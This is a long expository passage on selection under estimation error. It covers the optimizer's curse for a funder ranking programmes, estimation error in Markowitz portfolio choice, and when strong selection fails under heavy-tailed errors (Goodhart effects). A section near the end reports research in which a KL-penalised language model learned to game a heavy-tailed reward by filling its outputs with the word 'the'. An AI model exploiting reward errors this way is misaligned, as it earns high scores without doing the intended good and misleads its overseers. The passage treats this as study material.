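The last row describes the funder's actual position. According to its score, the chosen programme does about 4.6 times as much good per pound as a typical one, but its expected true lead of 0.57 corresponds to a factor of only about 1.8. The winning score is too high in about 98 percent of such choices, compared with 50 percent for the score of a programme picked at random.

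The winning score's lead of 1.53 divides among its sources in proportion to their variances. Real merit contributes 0.57, or 37 percent, which is the reliability of the score. Noise contributes 0.75 and specification error 0.21, which together make up the overstatement of 0.96. The error in the effect estimates has the same variance as the goal, so it alone contributes as much to the lead as real merit does.

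Although the two errors are independent, their effects on the overstatement don't simply add. Specification error alone would produce an overstatement of 0.29, and noise alone 0.81. Together they produce 0.96 rather than 1.10, because a programme that gets the highest score partly through one kind of error needs less of the other. If the funder eliminated the noise, the part of the overstatement due to specification error would rise from 0.21 to 0.29.

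Noise worsens the funder's choice directly and also removes most of the benefit of correcting the formula. With exact inputs, perfecting the formula would raise the true lead by 0.13, from 0.80 to 0.93. With the present estimates, it would raise the lead by only 0.04, from 0.57 to 0.61. Exact inputs would add 0.23 with the formula unchanged.

A larger pool increases the true lead and the overstatement in the same proportion. With 1,000 programmes, κ is 3.24, the true lead is 0.99 and the overstatement is 1.66. A growing overstatement is therefore not evidence that further selection does harm. Under these assumptions, the funder keeps gaining as the pool grows, but each added programme increases the gain by less than the one before.

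### Correlated errors and correlated values

Smith and Winkler noted that errors shared by the options reduce the expected disappointment. For the two equal programmes whose scores are each 1 too high or 1 too low, perfect positive correlation makes both scores wrong in the same direction. Choosing between them then does not favour overestimates, and the average overstatement falls from 0.5 to zero. With perfect negative correlation, one score is always too high and is the one chosen, so the average overstatement rises to 1.

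Correlation between true values has the opposite effect. If all the programmes benefit from the same good conditions, their true values differ less from one another, and errors affect the ranking more. Only the variance that options don't share affects the ranking, so when every pair of options has the same correlation, the funder can adapt the normal formulas by multiplying Var(G) by 1 − ρ_G and Var(E) by 1 − ρ_E, where ρ_G is the correlation between the true values of two options and ρ_E is the correlation between their errors.

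| Case | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Everything independent | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Effect estimates partly based on one trial | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| True values correlated at 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.06 |

The middle row uses the earlier example, where the error in each effect estimate has a shared part with an SD of 0.4. The choice improves and the average overstatement falls, but in any one decision the shared error may still make the 20 scores all too high or all too low.

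### Whether the top option is still the best bet

The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that an overoptimistic estimate does not mean the decision was bad. He had met the same problem in a 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu on decision trees, which are diagrams of choices and chance events. A planner can make the best available choice at every branch and still overestimate the value of the whole tree by adding up the winning estimates. The errors do not average out over many branches, because selection biases them all upward.

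Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the possible questions for experiments that compare treatments. Someone who wants a forecast needs the overstatement, the difference between the chosen treatment's score and its own true value. Someone who wants to know how much value the choice lost needs the regret, the true value of the best treatment minus that of the chosen one. The two are linked by the amount by which the top score exceeds the true value of the best treatment:

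overstatement = (top score − best true value) + regret.

The funder's overstatement of 0.96 is the sum of the term in brackets, about 0.60, and the regret, about 0.36. Confusing these quantities may also explain the wrong figures in the 2006 paper. Smith and Winkler did not describe the mistake in their simulation, but the published figures closely match the term in brackets. At a separation of 1.0, that term is 0.22 and the regret is 0.32, which add up to the corrected 0.54.

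Regret depends only on which option the chooser picks. In the normal model with equal error variances, every programme's expected true value is its score times the same r. Multiplying all the scores by 0.37 makes them more realistic but leaves their order unchanged, so the programme with the top score still has the highest expected true value. On average, the funder loses 0.36 compared with perfect knowledge, and no other way of using the same 20 scores would reduce that loss. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, picking the treatment with the highest uncorrected average also performed best on regret whenever the treatments differed, although other methods often gave better estimates of the winner's value.

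The overstatement does affect the decision when the funder compares the winner with something outside the ranking. Suppose the alternative is an established programme that leads the average by 1.0, a figure the funder knows almost exactly. The winner's score of 1.53 looks better, but its expected true lead is 0.57, so the established programme is the better choice. Berman and colleagues describe the same problem for companies that test new designs against a well-tested default.

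Unequal noise can also mean that the option with the highest score is not the best choice. Suppose programme A scores 1.5 above average, but its estimate comes from a tiny trial and has a total error SD of 1.0. Programme B scores 1.2 above average with an error SD of 0.5. The reliabilities are 0.2 and 0.5, so the expected true leads over the average are 0.30 for A and 0.60 for B. Options with noisier estimates are more likely to reach the top of a ranking by luck, and the funder can allow for this by shrinking their scores more.

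Known differences between groups have a similar effect. Suppose one type of programme has an average true value of 0 and another type 0.5, with the usual variances within each type. A programme of the weaker type that scores 1.5 has an expected true value of 0.56, compared with 0.80 for one of the stronger type that scores 1.3.

Errors that only some options share can also make the highest-scoring option a worse choice. If ten programmes rely on the same trial and all ten score unusually high, the trial's result was probably too favourable. A programme outside that group may then be the better choice, even with a slightly lower score.

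The error may also depend on the goal itself, as Choi and colleagues allow. For instance, a programme that reaches people in remote areas may do more good than others but leave poorer records, so that its score is too low. In the normal model, the expected true value then changes with the score at a rate of

(Var(G) + Cov(G, E))/Var(S).

A negative covariance between goal and error makes the score less informative. If the covariance is below −Var(G), choosing the top score does worse on average than choosing at random. This requires a correlation below −SD(G)/SD(E), or −0.77 in the running example. It cannot happen if the errors vary less than the goal. So if the errors are normal, a moderate tendency to underrate good programmes reduces the benefit of choosing the top score but does not reverse it.

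## Setting amounts from estimated inputs

A funder who divides a budget among all 20 programmes, rather than picking one, needs to know how far apart the scores are as well as their order. Errors too small to change the order therefore still change the amounts. Researchers have studied this problem longest in portfolio choice, where an investor divides money among assets whose returns and risks are estimated from past data.

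### The cost of estimated returns

In the model that Harry Markowitz published in 1952, the investor cares about the average and the variance of the portfolio's return. Let μ be the list of average returns on N risky assets, in excess of the return on a riskless one, and let Σ be the table of their variances and covariances. The investor chooses the weights w, the share of wealth in each risky asset, to maximise

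w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw.

The first term is the portfolio's average excess return. The second is a penalty for its variance, and γ is the investor's risk aversion. The rest of the money goes into the riskless asset. The investor can also borrow at the riskless rate or sell an asset short, which gives it a negative weight. The best weights are Σ⁻¹μ/γ. They are worth as much to the investor as a sure excess return of θ²/(2γ), where θ is the highest Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by SD) that any combination of the assets offers.

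Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, calculated the loss when the investor estimates μ from T periods of past returns and treats the estimates as exact. In their simplest case, the investor knows Σ, and returns are normal and independent across periods. The formula is correct, so the whole loss comes from what Kan and Zhou call estimation error, the use of estimates of μ in place of the true values.

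For a single asset with variance σ², the right weight is μ/(γσ²), so an error of e in the estimated return shifts the weight by e/(γσ²). A weight that is off by d causes a loss of (γ/2)σ²d², so this error causes a loss of e²/(2γσ²). The average of e² over many samples is σ²/T, so the average loss is 1/(2γT). The asset's variance cancels because a riskier asset's return is harder to estimate, but the investor holds less of it. Any N assets can be recombined into N uncorrelated portfolios, each with the same average loss, so the total is N/(2γT).

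The claimed value rises by the same amount. The investor calculates it from the square of the estimated return, which averages μ² + σ²/T instead of μ². Therefore, on average,

claimed value = θ²/(2γ) + N/(2γT),

value obtained = θ²/(2γ) − N/(2γT).

The overstatement is the difference between the two, N/(γT). Half of it is the amount by which the claim exceeds the best possible value, and the other half is regret.

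Suppose there are 25 assets, the squared monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.04 and γ is 3. With perfect knowledge, the portfolio would be worth 0.67 percent a month.

| Months of data | Claimed value, % a month | Value obtained, % a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.61 | −6.28 |
| 120 | 4.14 | −2.81 |
| 625 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

With ten years of data, the investor expects a large gain but would do better to hold no risky assets. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 such samples would lead to a portfolio with a positive value, so bad luck does not explain the result. Kan and Zhou point out that holding no risky assets is better on average whenever θ² is below N/T. Here the investor would need 25/0.04 = 625 months of data, or 52 years, to break even on average.

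Few investors could use 52 years of data even if they had them. Broadie notes in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters* that returns from forty years ago may be a poor guide to this year's returns. A longer record reduces the random error in the estimate but may bring it closer to an average that no longer applies.

The investor usually has to estimate Σ as well. By Kan and Zhou's formulas, the 25-asset portfolio based on 120 months is then worth −7.1 percent a month instead of −2.8 percent. Its positions are on average 29 percent larger than the correct ones, because noise in the estimated Σ inflates its inverse.

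### Dividing a budget among the 20 programmes

The same algebra applies to a funder if spending on each programme has diminishing returns. Suppose the first pound spent on a programme is worth b and the value of each further pound falls at a rate k, which is the same for all programmes. An amount a is then worth ba − (k/2)a². With a fixed budget, the best plan gives each programme an equal share plus (b − b̄)/k, where b̄ is the average b across programmes.

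If the funder uses estimates of b, the average gain over an equal split is

(N − 1)(v − s²)/(2k),

where v is the variance of the true values and s² is the variance of the errors, and no programme's amount falls to zero. The factor is N − 1 because an error common to all the programmes does not affect the split. The gain is positive only if v exceeds s², which means a reliability above one half.

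The scores in the running example fall short of that. If their variances, 0.25 for the goal and 0.42 for the error, described the value of the first pound instead of its logarithm, dividing the budget according to the raw scores would cause a loss equal to 68 percent of the gain from perfect information. Choosing the programme with the highest score would still be better than choosing at random.

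Multiplying all the scores by the reliability leaves a ranking unchanged but makes the amounts more equal. With a reliability of 0.37, the funder would then keep 37 percent of the gain from perfect information. For the investor who knows Σ, Kan and Zhou's corresponding factor is θ²/(θ² + N/T), or 0.16 in the 25-asset example. Holding 16 percent of the calculated positions turns the loss of 2.81 percent a month into a gain of 0.11 percent. But the factor depends on θ, which the investor does not know.

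### Where the largest weights go

Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the main problem with this kind of optimisation is that it tends to maximise the effects of errors in the inputs. An asset receives a large weight if its estimated return is high and its estimated risk and correlations are low. Each estimate is partly error, so the largest weights tend to go to the assets whose errors make them look best.

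Broadie simulated 24 months of returns on five assets with true average returns of 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2 percent a month. The estimated averages were −0.9, 0.2, 4.2, 2.2 and 2.8. An investor seeking the highest return would put everything into the third asset, whose estimate had the largest favourable error, and would expect 4.2 percent a month but average 1.4, compared with 2.2 from the fifth asset.

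Broadie repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found that low-risk portfolios are much easier to estimate accurately than high-return ones. For the portfolio with the highest return, the typical error in the return fell from 0.70 points with 24 months of data to 0.21 with 600. For the portfolio with the lowest variance, the typical error in the standard deviation fell from 0.51 points to 0.02 with the same increase in data.

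When two assets are similar, a small error in an estimated return can produce extreme portfolio weights. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, imagine two assets that both return 8 percent a year with an SD of 20 percent and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If the investor estimates the first return as 9 percent, the optimal weights become 635 percent and −535 percent. The two assets move almost together, so buying the first and selling the second appears to earn an extra percentage point at little risk. The portfolio's estimated return is 14.4 percent, but its true return is still 8 percent and its SD rises to 26 percent.

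### Which errors cost most

Unstable weights do not always mean poor results. Best and Grauer (1991) calculated how optimal portfolios respond when one asset's average return changes. If the weights only had to add up to one, the weights, return and variance could all be extremely sensitive. When they also ruled out negative weights, a surprisingly small increase in one asset's average return still removed half the assets from the portfolio but hardly changed its return or risk.

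Chopra and Ziemba (1993) tested which inputs matter most. They took ten stocks from the Dow Jones Industrial Average and treated the estimated returns and covariances as the truth. They multiplied some of these inputs by random factors with a standard deviation of 5 to 20 percent and optimised the portfolio without short selling, 100 times for each case. Errors in average returns caused losses more than ten times as large as errors in variances did, and more than twenty times as large as errors in covariances did. Bengtsson (2003) describes and partly repeats the study in *The Impact of Estimation Error on Portfolio Selection*.

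Bengtsson used 30 stocks and 10,000 repetitions and found much smaller losses than Chopra and Ziemba, at most 0.15 percent without short selling. He attributed the difference to a mistake by Chopra and Ziemba. But he expressed each loss as a share of the investor's whole wealth at the end of the month. Coca-Cola, the stock with the highest average return in his data, earned about 2.15 percent a month, so a loss of 0.15 percent of wealth is about 7 percent of that return. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of denominator.

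His comparison between inputs does not depend on that choice. For an investor with a risk aversion of 5 and input errors of 10 percent, errors in average returns caused losses 7.6 times as large as errors in the whole covariance table. When the investor could sell short up to 10 percent in each stock, the ratio fell to 1.3. For very cautious investors, errors in covariances caused larger losses than errors in average returns.

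Equal percentage errors are also unrealistic. Bengtsson estimated from ten years of monthly data that the typical error was about 61 percent for average returns, 7 percent for variances and 14 percent for covariances. With errors of these sizes, average returns always mattered most if short selling was impossible, but not always if it was allowed. Using the traditional formula when a modified version was correct mattered little by comparison, because investors still chose nearly the same portfolio.

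The two kinds of error also magnify each other. With 10 assets, 60 months of data and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2, Kan and Zhou's formulas give a loss of 417 percent of the attainable value from errors in average returns alone and 43 percent from errors in Σ alone. Together they give a loss of 847 percent, far more than the sum, because errors in Σ enlarge the positions the investor takes based on wrong return estimates.

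### Equal weights as a benchmark

An investor who puts 1/N of the money into each of N assets needs no estimates. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with 14 optimising models, including several designed to deal with estimation error. They used seven sets of monthly returns, mostly on ready-made portfolios such as industry sectors and national stock indexes. According to the 2006 draft, each month they estimated the inputs from the previous 60 or 120 months, set the weights and recorded the next month's return.

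No model was consistently better than equal weights on the Sharpe ratio, the value to the investor or the amount of trading required. The possible gain from optimising was substantial. In the data on American sectors, the best portfolio in hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, against 0.19 for equal weights. The model that did best on the Sharpe ratio chose the lowest-variance portfolio without short selling and ignored estimated returns, but its advantage over equal weights was not statistically significant in any of the seven datasets.

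DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that, at Sharpe ratios typical of American stocks, the plain Markowitz method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 with 50. These periods are longer than the 625 months in the earlier example mainly because equal weights are harder to beat than holding nothing. If the investor knows Σ, the optimised portfolio's squared Sharpe ratio must exceed that of equal weights by more than N/T. With squared ratios of 0.04 and 0.03, 25 assets need 2,500 months.

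The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularised the larger figure as five hundred years of data. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins traced the claim to its source and found that the popular version oversimplified it. The figure applies to the plain method under assumed Sharpe ratios, although in simulations the improved methods also needed very long records.

The lack of significant differences also doesn't prove that equal weights are as good. Suppose a test covers 30 years and the two portfolios' returns have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between their monthly Sharpe ratios then has a standard error of about 0.03, so a real advantage of 0.05 would be significant only about a third of the time.

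Some practitioners object that the test used poor inputs. An article in Benefits Canada argues that equal weighting leaves out essential investment knowledge, and that investors can improve their inputs, for instance by allowing for different market conditions. This is a fair objection for investors who have good information besides past averages, but they still need to show that their forecasts are more accurate.

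Others reject the idea of error maximisation. Kritzman called it hype in a 2006 paper based on two examples, and Michaud (2019) replied in a comment. The practitioners' chapter *Error Maximization* describes sensitivity to input errors as a fallacy, but accepts that optimisation puts too much into assets with overestimated returns and that adding more assets usually makes this worse. Best and Grauer's second result supports the sceptics, because confusing two similar assets does little harm if the investor cannot sell either short. If short selling is allowed, similarity gives no protection, because the average loss of N/(2γT) does not depend on the correlations between the assets.

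Later work has not settled which method is best. In a doctoral paper, Li reports a strategy that beat both equal weights and the corresponding plain optimisation by a significant margin on new data. Lassance, Martín-Utrera and Simaan point out that the value of an optimised portfolio also varies from one sample of data to another. In their analysis, combinations of portfolios balanced average value against this variation better than any single portfolio. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026) still cites the result of DeMiguel and colleagues as evidence that the plain method needs a large sample to beat equal weights.

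### Limits on weights

The simplest remedy is to forbid negative weights or to cap large ones. In the example with two nearly identical assets, a ban on short selling changes the weights from 635 and −535 percent to 100 and 0. The investor still picks the wrong mixture, but the true return is 8 percent and the SD is back to 20.

DeMiguel and colleagues explain that a ban on short selling has the same effect as raising the estimated returns of the assets the investor would otherwise sell short. In their tests, limits modestly improved the optimising models' results and greatly reduced trading. Models that tried to correct for estimation error but had no limits did much worse than those with limits.

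Limits make the portfolio worse when the estimates are right. If the first asset really did return 9 percent, the extreme portfolio would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.55, while the one without short selling would have 0.45. The rule also treats all estimates alike, however well supported they are. Some rules fall between a ban on short selling and equal weights. DeMiguel and colleagues tested one that requires every asset to receive at least half the weight it would have under equal weighting.

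### Robust optimisation

Robust optimisation replaces the single estimate with a range of plausible inputs and chooses the weights whose worst result within that range is best. For returns, the range is often an ellipsoid around the estimates, which is the several-variable version of a confidence interval. If its shape follows the estimation error Σ/T and its radius is κ, the investor maximises

w′μ̂ − κ√(w′Σw/T) − (γ/2) w′Σw,

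where μ̂ is the list of estimated returns. The new middle term is a penalty for uncertainty about the average return. When a riskless asset is available, the solution multiplies all the ordinary weights by 1 − κ/(θ̂√T), where θ̂ is the estimated Sharpe ratio, or by zero if this factor is negative.

The choice of κ strongly affects how much the investor holds in risky assets. In the example with 25 assets and 120 months, a typical θ̂ is about 0.50. A 95 percent confidence region has a κ of about 6.1, which makes the factor negative, so the investor holds no risky assets. A 50 percent region has a κ of about 4.9, and the investor holds about 10 percent of the ordinary positions. The best share on average was 16 percent, so even the smaller region is too cautious here. A worst-case rule protects against bad inputs but gives up some average return, and the data do not determine how much protection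 to choose.

DeMiguel and colleagues report a finding by Garlappi, Uppal and Wang that, if the investor cannot use the riskless asset, greater caution moves the weights towards the portfolio with the lowest variance. Other shapes of the range also change the mixture of assets. Cornuéjols, Elçi and Köppe (2022) show that ellipsoids that ignore correlations between the errors can make the loss in expected return arbitrarily small, but the investor must still find a suitable ellipsoid without knowing the true returns.

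### Fitting the estimates to the decision

The usual procedure is to make the estimates as accurate as possible and then optimise as if they were exact. Decision-focused estimation, one of the predict-then-optimise methods, instead chooses the estimates that would have led to the best decisions in past data. It therefore gives much more weight to an error that moves money between two leading programmes than to one about a programme that would receive nothing anyway, which counts for little. The method should help most when a forecasting model is too simple to be accurate everywhere.

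Kan and Zhou give a small-scale example. The standard estimates of μ and Σ are those that make the observed returns most probable, but they do not lead to the best portfolio. Multiplying the resulting weights by

(T − N − 1)(T − N − 4)/(T(T − 2))

gives a higher average value whatever the true returns and risks are. With 25 assets and 120 months, the multiplier is 0.60, and the portfolio's value rises from −7.1 to −2.2 percent a month. The adjustment is free, since it depends only on N and T, but in this example it does not make optimising worthwhile.

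A more direct approach skips the forecasts and chooses a rule that sets assets' weights from their characteristics, based on how the rule would have performed in the past. *An Empirical Assessment of Characteristics and Optimal Portfolios* (2021) found that overfitting still made the chosen portfolios perform worse on new data. Fitting the rule with a heavier penalty for extreme losses than the investor wanted reduced the problem. For example, an investor with a risk aversion of 4 got the best results from a rule fitted with a risk aversion of 7.

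For a risk aversion of 10, the best portfolio was worth between 0.22 and 0.63 percent a month, with 95 percent confidence. But the study tested 1,988 portfolios on new data, and the best of so many is likely to look better than it is. Fitting to decisions also requires a record of past outcomes, which a funder may not have, and the fitted estimates may work poorly for anyone with a different goal or budget.

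## Checking whether rare large errors will dominate

In the running example the errors are normally distributed, and the funder gains a little from every programme added to the pool. This can reverse if a few errors are much larger than the rest, because a bigger pool is more likely to contain an option with one of those errors, and that option tends to get the highest score whatever its true value.

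### One gross error in a hundred scores

Suppose candidates' true values are normally distributed with an SD of 1, and every score contains normal noise with an SD of 0.5. One score in a hundred is also 5 too high, perhaps because someone typed a figure into the wrong column. Together, the noise and the gross errors have a variance of about 0.50. The table compares the average true value of the highest-scoring candidate under these errors with the average under normal errors of the same variance.

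| Candidates | Normal error | Noise plus gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.05 | 1.04 |
| 250 | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 3.15 | 2.24 |

With ten candidates, the two kinds of error do about equal damage. With gross errors, the pick's true value peaks at about 1.4 for pools of 20 to 30 candidates, then falls because larger pools are more likely to contain a gross error. The chance of having none is 78 percent in a pool of 25 but only 37 percent in a pool of 100. A candidate with a gross error usually wins, and its true value is close to average.

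The pick's true value recovers in very large pools because the gross error is always 5. Among 1,000 candidates, about ten have that error, and the best of those ten tends to win, so the chooser is in effect selecting from 1 percent of the pool. The pick is still no better than it was with 25 candidates until the pool reaches about 1,100. If the gross errors varied in size and had no practical limit, the true value might never recover.

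### When strong selection works and when it fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two theorems about this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They model selection as keeping only the options whose score S is at least t, and then let t rise without limit. Both theorems assume that the error, E = S − G, is independent of the goal G.

The light-tailed theorem requires that P(E > x + 1)/P(E > x) goes to zero as x grows, meaning the error's tail eventually falls faster than any exponential. It also requires the goal to have a finite average and no upper limit. Under these conditions, the average goal of the selected options grows without limit. Normal errors meet the tail condition, and so do the gross errors in the table.

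The heavy-tailed theorem has three conditions:

- The goal has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single error does. Lognormal and power-law errors are examples.
- The goal has a much lighter tail than the error. For some p greater than 1, xᵖ P(G > x)/P(E > x) goes to zero as x grows.

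The average goal value of the selected options then returns to the average for all options. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although "catastrophic" here means only that extreme selection brings no improvement.

Both proofs depend on how large an error each option needs to reach the threshold t. An option with goal g needs an error of at least t − g, so an option that is one unit better can pass with an error one unit smaller. If the noise is normal with an SD of 1, an error above 4 is about 110 times as likely as one above 5, so the better option is much more likely to pass. If instead P(E > x) = 1/x³, an error above 99 is only 3 percent more likely than one above 100, so good and bad options pass almost equally often.

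If errors are light-tailed, then for any level c, however high, almost all the selected options will have a goal value of at least c once the threshold t is high enough. An option with a goal value below c needs an error above t − c to pass, while one above c + 1 can pass with an error of t − c − 1. As t rises, errors above t − c become vanishingly rare compared with errors of at least t − c − 1.

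In the heavy-tailed case, the proof has to show that the typical selected option has an ordinary goal value and an extreme error. High scores that come almost entirely from the goal value are too rare to matter, because the goal value has a lighter tail than the error. When errors are subexponential, a high score is also much more likely to come from a single extreme error than from a goal value and an error that are both fairly large.

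If the error is independent of an option's true value, selection cannot make the average outcome worse than random choice. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise. An option with true value g and error E passes a threshold t with probability P(E ≥ t − g). This probability never falls as g rises, so selection never gives a worse option more weight than a better one. The same holds for best-of-n selection, because a better candidate is at least as likely to win as a worse one.

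Exponential errors fall between the cases the two theorems cover. The chance of an error exceeding a given size falls by the same factor with each added unit, so a better option has the same relative advantage at every threshold. With a normal goal of SD 1 and an exponential error of SD 0.5, the average goal of the selected options levels off at 2, after which stricter selection neither helps nor harms.

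Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n selection with up to 65,536 candidates. The goal had an SD of 2, and the error had an SD of 1 in all but one case. With normal errors, the selected candidate's true value rose throughout. With lognormal errors or errors from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails, it began to fall at around 100 or 1,000 candidates in five of six cases, and only near the end of the range in the sixth. In all six, four-fifths of the variance in the scores came from the goal, so someone who looked only at the variances would have expected selection to work well. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has a tail so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection hardly helped at any number of candidates.

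### Weak and strong Goodhart effects

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang looked instead at the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring fraction α of options. They call the effect weak if this correlation approaches zero as α shrinks, and strong if it becomes negative.

The clearest results are for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the correlation reaches exactly zero and the average goal stops rising. With power-law errors, the correlation becomes negative and the average goal falls back towards one half. The correlation becomes negative because a power-law error that passes a high level exceeds it, on average, by an amount proportional to that level. A poor option needs a larger error to reach the threshold, so it also overshoots by more. Among the selected options, the worst therefore tend to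 have the highest scores.

For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for the smallest fraction that is safe to select:

α ≈ √(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between score and goal across all options. The right-hand side is the ratio of the error's SD to the goal's. With a correlation of 0.9, they advise against selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent. With 0.99, the limit is 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

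These figures apply to a narrow case, because their derivation assumes a bounded goal, independent power-law errors and a small ratio of error to goal. The derivation also omits a factor that depends on the tail. For the power law in the paper's illustration, including this factor raises the limit to 2.2 times the rule's value. If the goal also has a power-law tail, harm can start much later. In one of the paper's examples, the rule gives 1 in 256, but the correlation turns negative only at about 1 in 4 million.

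The rule is far too cautious when errors are light-tailed. In the example with gross errors, the correlation is 0.82 and the rule would stop at the top 71 percent, although the pick keeps improving until the chooser takes only about the top 4 percent. For the funder's 20 programmes, the formula gives more than 100 percent, which would rule out any selection, but selection always helps in the normal model.

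For a bounded goal with lognormal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had only numerical results, in which the average goal appeared to rise, fall and then rise again to a new high. They warned that the computation might be unreliable. The heavy-tailed theorem covers this case, so any second rise must eventually reverse.

### Penalties for moving away from the original model

Developers who train a language model on human feedback often subtract β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original from the reward. This penalty is meant to keep the model close to the outputs for which the reward is accurate. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty does not prevent catastrophic Goodhart if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed.

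Their proof starts from the original model and raises the probability of outputs with a reward above t to c/t. This raises the average reward by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/P(reward > t)), which goes to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy. Suppose P(reward > t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and t is a million. The new model produces an output with a reward above a million once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward is at least 10 higher, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. If the tail were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same gain would require a divergence close to 10.

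If the goal is light-tailed, a model this close to the original can't be much better on average. It can therefore earn an arbitrarily high reward without doing any more good.

A penalty works when the errors are independent of the goal and their tails fall faster than any exponential. The best model under a penalty of weight β multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). If the reward is the goal G plus the error E, this factor splits into e^(G/β) and e^(E/β). The model therefore favours outputs with high G whatever their errors, and the average of G grows without limit as β shrinks. With exponential errors, the penalised reward has no maximum once β is small enough.

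Kwa and colleagues tested whether training would find the harmful models that exist in theory. They added a heavy-tailed bonus to the reward of a billion-parameter language model, based on how often the word "the" appeared, and adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its outputs consisted largely of that word, and the reward passed a billion. They noted that capping the reward would have prevented this. But a cap can create specification error when the goal itself is heavy-tailed. For example, a capped reward gives a trading program no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

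*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n selection avoids the worst of this problem. If the chance of a reward above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), with θ > 0, the selected response's reward grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ), so a small amount of selection cannot produce an enormous reward. This limits the score, but the true value can still decline. If θ is below 1, errors with such a tail are subexponential, and the heavy-tailed theorem applies when the goal is normally distributed.

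### Errors that depend on the goal

Light-tailed errors are not enough for strong selection to succeed if the errors depend on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is normal with an SD of 1. Options with a goal between −1 and 1 have normal errors with an SD of 2, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of the goal. Very high scores still come almost entirely from the options with errors, so the average goal of the selected options never exceeds 1. As selection gets stronger, this average approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because within that range a better option needs a smaller error to reach the same score. If every option had the same noise, the average goal would grow without limit. Measuring the best options perfectly makes strong selection worse here, because they can no longer get the large positive errors that raise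 other options' scores.

The outcome can also be worse than random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. In their example, worse options have heavier-tailed errors, so the most extreme scores come from the worst options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two forms of dependence. In the first, the goal and error are jointly normal. As the earlier formula for dependent normal errors implies, selection keeps helping if the goal varies more than the error. They call this case benign because the average goal keeps growing, even though its correlation with the score among the selected options goes to zero. They also redefine a strong effect as one where the goal falls to its lowest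 possible value, and a weak effect as one where it stays below some level short of its maximum. Under these definitions, the independent power-law errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang described as causing a strong effect cause a weak one.

Their other case has an exponential goal with an average of 1 and a power-law error. The chance that the error exceeds x times its minimum, for an option with goal g, is

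exp(−g(xᵏ − 1)),

where a larger k means a lighter tail. Large errors therefore happen mainly to options with g close to zero. Among options whose error exceeds x times the minimum, the average goal is 1/xᵏ. At x = 10, this is 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.001 for k = 3. With independent errors it would have stayed near 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's conclusion that the lighter tail does more harm holds at a fixed threshold, but a lighter tail also means that fewer options pass. The share that passes is also about 1/xᵏ, so selecting the top 1 percent leaves an average goal of about 0.01 for any k. When the same share is selected, the damage comes from the dependence, and the weight of the tail hardly matters.

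### Errors that multiply

Before the funder takes logarithms, the score is a product of inputs, so their errors multiply. In logarithms the errors add, and a sum of many independent errors of similar size is roughly normal. The combined error factor is therefore roughly lognormal, though the approximation is least accurate in the far tail. Lognormal errors are heavy-tailed, so the funder might conclude that extreme selection will fail.

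The heavy-tailed theorem applies when the error is added to the goal and independent of it. Here the raw score is the true benefit times an error factor, so the added error is the benefit times (factor − 1). This error is larger for programmes that do more good, so the independence assumption fails.

A programme that is twice as good needs an error factor only half as large to reach the same threshold. With lognormal factors, this advantage grows without limit as the threshold rises. The logarithms of the goal and error are independent and normal, so the light-tailed theorem applies to them. In the running example, the expected benefit is proportional to the raw score to the power 0.37, so a programme with a score ten times as high is expected to do about 2.4 times as much good.

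Adding the same two quantities gives the opposite result. Suppose the score is the sum of a lognormal benefit with a log-scale SD of 0.5 and an independent lognormal error with a log-scale SD of 0.65. The error has the heavier tail and the conditions of the heavy-tailed theorem hold, so as the threshold rises, the average benefit of the selected programmes returns to that of all programmes.

Taking logarithms does not change the ranking and only helps the chooser see which theorem applies. Repeated measurements can indicate the right scale. The errors multiply if two counts of a programme's recipients tend to differ by the same percentage for large and small programmes, and add if the counts tend to differ by the same number of people.

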